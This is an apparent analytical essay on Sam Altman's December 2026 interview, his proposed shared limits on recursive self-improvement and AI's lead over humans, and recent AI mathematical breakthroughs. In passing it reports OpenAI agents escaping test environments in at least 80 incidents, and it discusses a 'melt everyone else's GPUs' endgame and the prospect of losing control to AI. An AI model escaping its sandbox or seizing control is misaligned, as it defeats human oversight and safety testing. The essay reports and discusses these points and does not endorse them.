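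The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. (The actual error is 38,263.) The proof extends this kind of bound to numbers far too large to check, and the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that the solution seemed to show AI making discoveries on its own. Because Alpöge was involved, it is a weaker example of that than the 3-SAT algorithm.

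A less famous result came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that anyone could buy. The problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a network. Earlier methods either made random choices or took time that grew slightly faster than the number of possible cables. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method with neither drawback. They wrote that the model had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three verified, simplified and clarified the work.

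These four results are among many recent ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved in 1992–2025 combined, so the rate was at least 70 times the earlier average. Djbinder also found no sign that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

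The count measures a jump in ability, but it can't show whether the pace will keep rising, because only 68 problems remain on the list and they would last about a year at the same rate. People posed all these problems, and none of the four solutions above is a better AI system. Someone who thinks the singularity begins with recursive self-improvement could therefore be astonished by the autumn's results and still say the singularity hasn't begun.

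### The interview of 6 December

Altman spoke for about 46 minutes on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with its co-founder Ben Horowitz and the host Erik Torenberg. In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "the SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity."

He departed from that wording when he asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" In 凤凰网's Chinese translation, he also says that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is how odd time has come to feel. AGI 2050's edited translation has "this great change" instead, so he may not have said "singularity" there, but either way he was describing something he already felt.

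Altman's reason for the feeling is close to Vinge's idea of the singularity. In AGI 2050's version, he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and in 2020 they could still roughly make out 2025, but now he can't say anything about 2029 with confidence. He probably overrates past forecasters, since few people in 2000 expected smartphones and social media to take up so much of the day, and few in 2020 expected ChatGPT. But he is right about mathematics in 2026. He said it would be hard to find any expert who had predicted in January what models could do by December.

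One of the hosts remarked that no human would write a 250,000-page proof. He probably meant the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since its original computer-checked version ran to 17.4 million lines, which would fill 250,000 pages at about 70 lines a page. Altman replied that watching a model write more than ten million lines of proof code in a few hours makes it clear that this is a new kind of intelligence.

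Altman expected the next generation of models to invent things that were previously impossible to invent, if they had enough computing power and "a data loop of some sort", such as a coding agent's cycle of edits and tests. His examples ranged from video games and chips to nanobots and space elevators. The loop is quick for a game because a computer can run each new version immediately. A space elevator needs a cable at least 36,000 kilometres long, so it would be impractical to build and test many versions.

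Altman expected major progress in biology and medicine in 2027 but had no strong intuition about how much experiments in the physical world would slow AI down. AI can shorten the search for a drug, but doctors still have to wait to see whether patients get better. Sanders gives the example of a lung drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. In September the company gave it to the first patient in a new 52-week trial with 320 patients.

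Altman also thought people would look back on the common cold as unimaginable. Eliminating colds may be harder than it sounds, because more than 200 viruses cause them. He gave no date for the end of colds or for the singularity.

Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and expected society to become much richer even though gross domestic product (GDP) might fall. This is possible if GDP is measured in current prices. Suppose AI cuts the price of a legal document from $500 to $1. If people then order 100 times as many, they spend $100 where they used to spend $500, so GDP falls even though they get far more for their money. Real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, should still rise. But AI does not make land cheaper in this way, and low prices are little help to people who have lost their income.

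### The limits Altman wants

Altman said his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong was "not super-high", so he wanted limits on how fast and how far RSI could go. He called himself a natural-born technological accelerationist and said he reached this conclusion with regret, but cared more about people staying in control of the future.

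The translations don't quite support Sanders's report that Altman wanted governments to impose such limits. In them, Altman says that *society* will want a ceiling on how much smarter than people models may become, and Stanciuc quotes him as asking for "common limits". He did want government to take the lead in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, and he thought the government should decide who sees what, and when. An interviewer suggested that companies build safer encryption before they look for ways to break the old kind. Altman replied that testing a defence usually means learning how to attack it, although a completely new type of encryption might avoid some of that work.

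Altman and Greg Brockman published the general proposal on 30 November in an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted leading AI developers to agree on limits that would rise over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase. The essay's strongest statement, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. On this view, solving the alignment problem, which Altman had put first in his 2025 essay, would not be enough.

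In the interview Altman described one possible form of limit, a cap based on perplexity. This number measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N)·Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on intelligence would mean that perplexity could not fall below some value. OpenAI had recently begun to publish the perplexity of its internal models.

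Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is a poor measure of the gap in intelligence between people and machines that worries Altman. Even small language models already predict text better than people do. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies of a model work together. According to AGI 2050, Altman called swarms of agents an entirely new dimension of scaling, in which 10,000 agents work without a leader and drop an idea as soon as they find a better one. Under the same cap, a company with more chips could achieve far more than one with fewer. Altman said he would tie the cap to safety tests and to the intelligence gap, and that OpenAI was still working out the details with other developers.

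He did not think the ceiling had to last for ever, "because I think people will get smarter". Machines could explain things to them better, or biological discoveries and brain implants could raise their abilities. This recalls Kurzweil's expectation that enhanced people will keep up with machines, and Altman's own "merge" of 2017. Better explanations are more realistic in the near future, but they have a weakness as a basis for control. People who understand a system only through its explanations of itself have to trust it before they can check it.

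### July and December compared

| | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | "We" are in the singularity | On its eve, though he also spoke of living through it |
| Main danger | A few people or companies control AI | People lose control to AI they can't understand; concentrated power is still a danger |
| Remedy | Powerful, cheap AI for everyone | Shared limits on self-improvement and on AI's lead over people |
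| Tone | Excited | Hopeful about living standards, regretful about limits |

Altman's remedy changed the most. The interviewers asked him about a proposal that companies release a model to the public before using it to build the next one. The translators disagree about whether the proposal came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel or from Dario Amodei. It would have served Altman's July aim well, since insiders could no longer use a secret model to develop its successors. Altman agreed with the aim but said that limits on self-improvement seemed more important to him than "just saying that everybody gets to use the models" first.

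In December, Altman was still concerned about the two dangers he described in his September post. He named two corresponding principles, that people should keep control of the future and that power should not be concentrated in a single model, company or person. He wanted there to be several leading AI companies, and he thought that open-source models would help but that access to computing power mattered more.

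The principles can conflict, because someone has to enforce a limit, and whoever can stop every company from training a better model has a great deal of power. Altman warned in July against trading liberty for safety, so he would have to explain why his own limits are a better trade. His best answer is probably that they would restrict developers, including OpenAI, but not ordinary users.

### Why he might have changed the claim

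The simplest explanation would be that Altman changed his mind, and there is some evidence for it. In the headline of a Chinese translation of his August interview with David Senra, he says that he misjudged several things and that AI is not changing the world that fast. If he had expected offices and factories to change as quickly as the models did, slow adoption would be a reason to predict a later date for the singularity.

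Altman had, however, held much of the December position on limits for years. In 2023 he, Brockman and a co-author wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI improves each year. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported within days of the July interview that he supported pacing AI's progress, so even in July he did not believe that wide access was enough.

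His emphasis then shifted gradually. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In October he still told Politico that AI's benefits justify some harm, and Stanciuc reported that he still saw a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. That month he also told his staff about three paths the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. That outcome would be an extreme case of the concentrated power he had warned of in July.

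By *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman was asking for "more caution, not less caution" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He said it was bad that companies were racing "in the fog of war". *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also told the newspaper that day that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and that people in Silicon Valley increasingly considered or even advocated it. He and Brockman both opposed handing over control but differed over the risks and what to do about them, so the essay they signed twelve days later may be a compromise.

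A shift in what Altman meant by "singularity" explains his move from "in" to "on the eve" better than a change of mind does. In July he was describing a gradual process with no tipping point, while in December he talked about full recursive self-improvement, a button that nobody had yet pushed. Both statements can be true, because the gradual process can be well under way before anyone pushes the button. This would also explain how he could use both senses in one interview, though he again left the word undefined.

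A wish to please the audience is a less likely reason. *Relentless* is for people who start companies, and a16z invests in them. Horowitz and Torenberg called themselves natural accelerationists too. Altman would hardly have asked for a speed limit if he had only wanted to please them. He may have been thinking of the wider public. In October he told Cheeky Pint that his field had not done "a great job" of explaining why AI's possible harms are worth it, and that people pictured a future with no job and no control over their lives. In December, AGI 2050 reports, he compared the industry's old message to an invitation to become a "happy pet" and called it the wrong direction for development as well as bad communication.

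Commercial and political motives could explain the timing. Katz noted that Altman questioned Anthropic's safety the day before the company's expected stock-market debut. The essay of 30 November came out hours after Amodei called for a "speed limit" of his own. OpenAI was having trouble raising money, and a company that would struggle to pay to keep up with its competitors can more easily accept a shared limit. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. EconoTimes reported in November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted a court to make OpenAI stop its agents from escaping test environments, after at least 80 incidents.

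Some facts count against a purely commercial explanation. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, although Brockman's are worth at least $30 billion, according to 凤凰网. A company seeking future shareholders would also not normally propose a limit on how good its product may become. OpenAI's chief scientist had asked for a common limit a week before Amodei's essay, so the company did not simply copy its rival. Commercial motives may have affected when and how forcefully Altman spoke, but the record since 2023 suggests he believes at least part of what he said.

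### First reactions

News outlets gave his warning more attention than they had in July. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026), a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, put both the claim and the risks in its headline, and Stanciuc's headline paired the singularity with shared limits. The coverage still changed some details. 凤凰网's introduction attributes to Altman the line that history is no longer a reliable guide, but its transcript shows an interviewer saying it.

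Horowitz responded during the interview that people had always had time to learn to live with a new technology, ever since fire, and that he worried they no longer did. He thought no company could stop alone. He also said Demis Hassabis had told him that Google DeepMind had been the first to think of AI improving itself, but had stepped back from the idea because existing methods were already producing so much of value. That is hard to reconcile with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had said a week earlier about its recent gains. Altman was fairly optimistic that the companies would reach an agreement, because many people in the industry shared Horowitz's worry.

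Sanders noted that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complex. Landymore had been more sarcastic on 1 December, comparing the essay to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Landymore wrote that the head of one of the biggest AI companies fears AI is moving too fast, adding, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

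The joke is partly fair. Altman doesn't need anyone's agreement to slow OpenAI down, though an agreement among all the companies would achieve more than one company's restraint. Amodei had at least announced some steps Anthropic would take alone. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.
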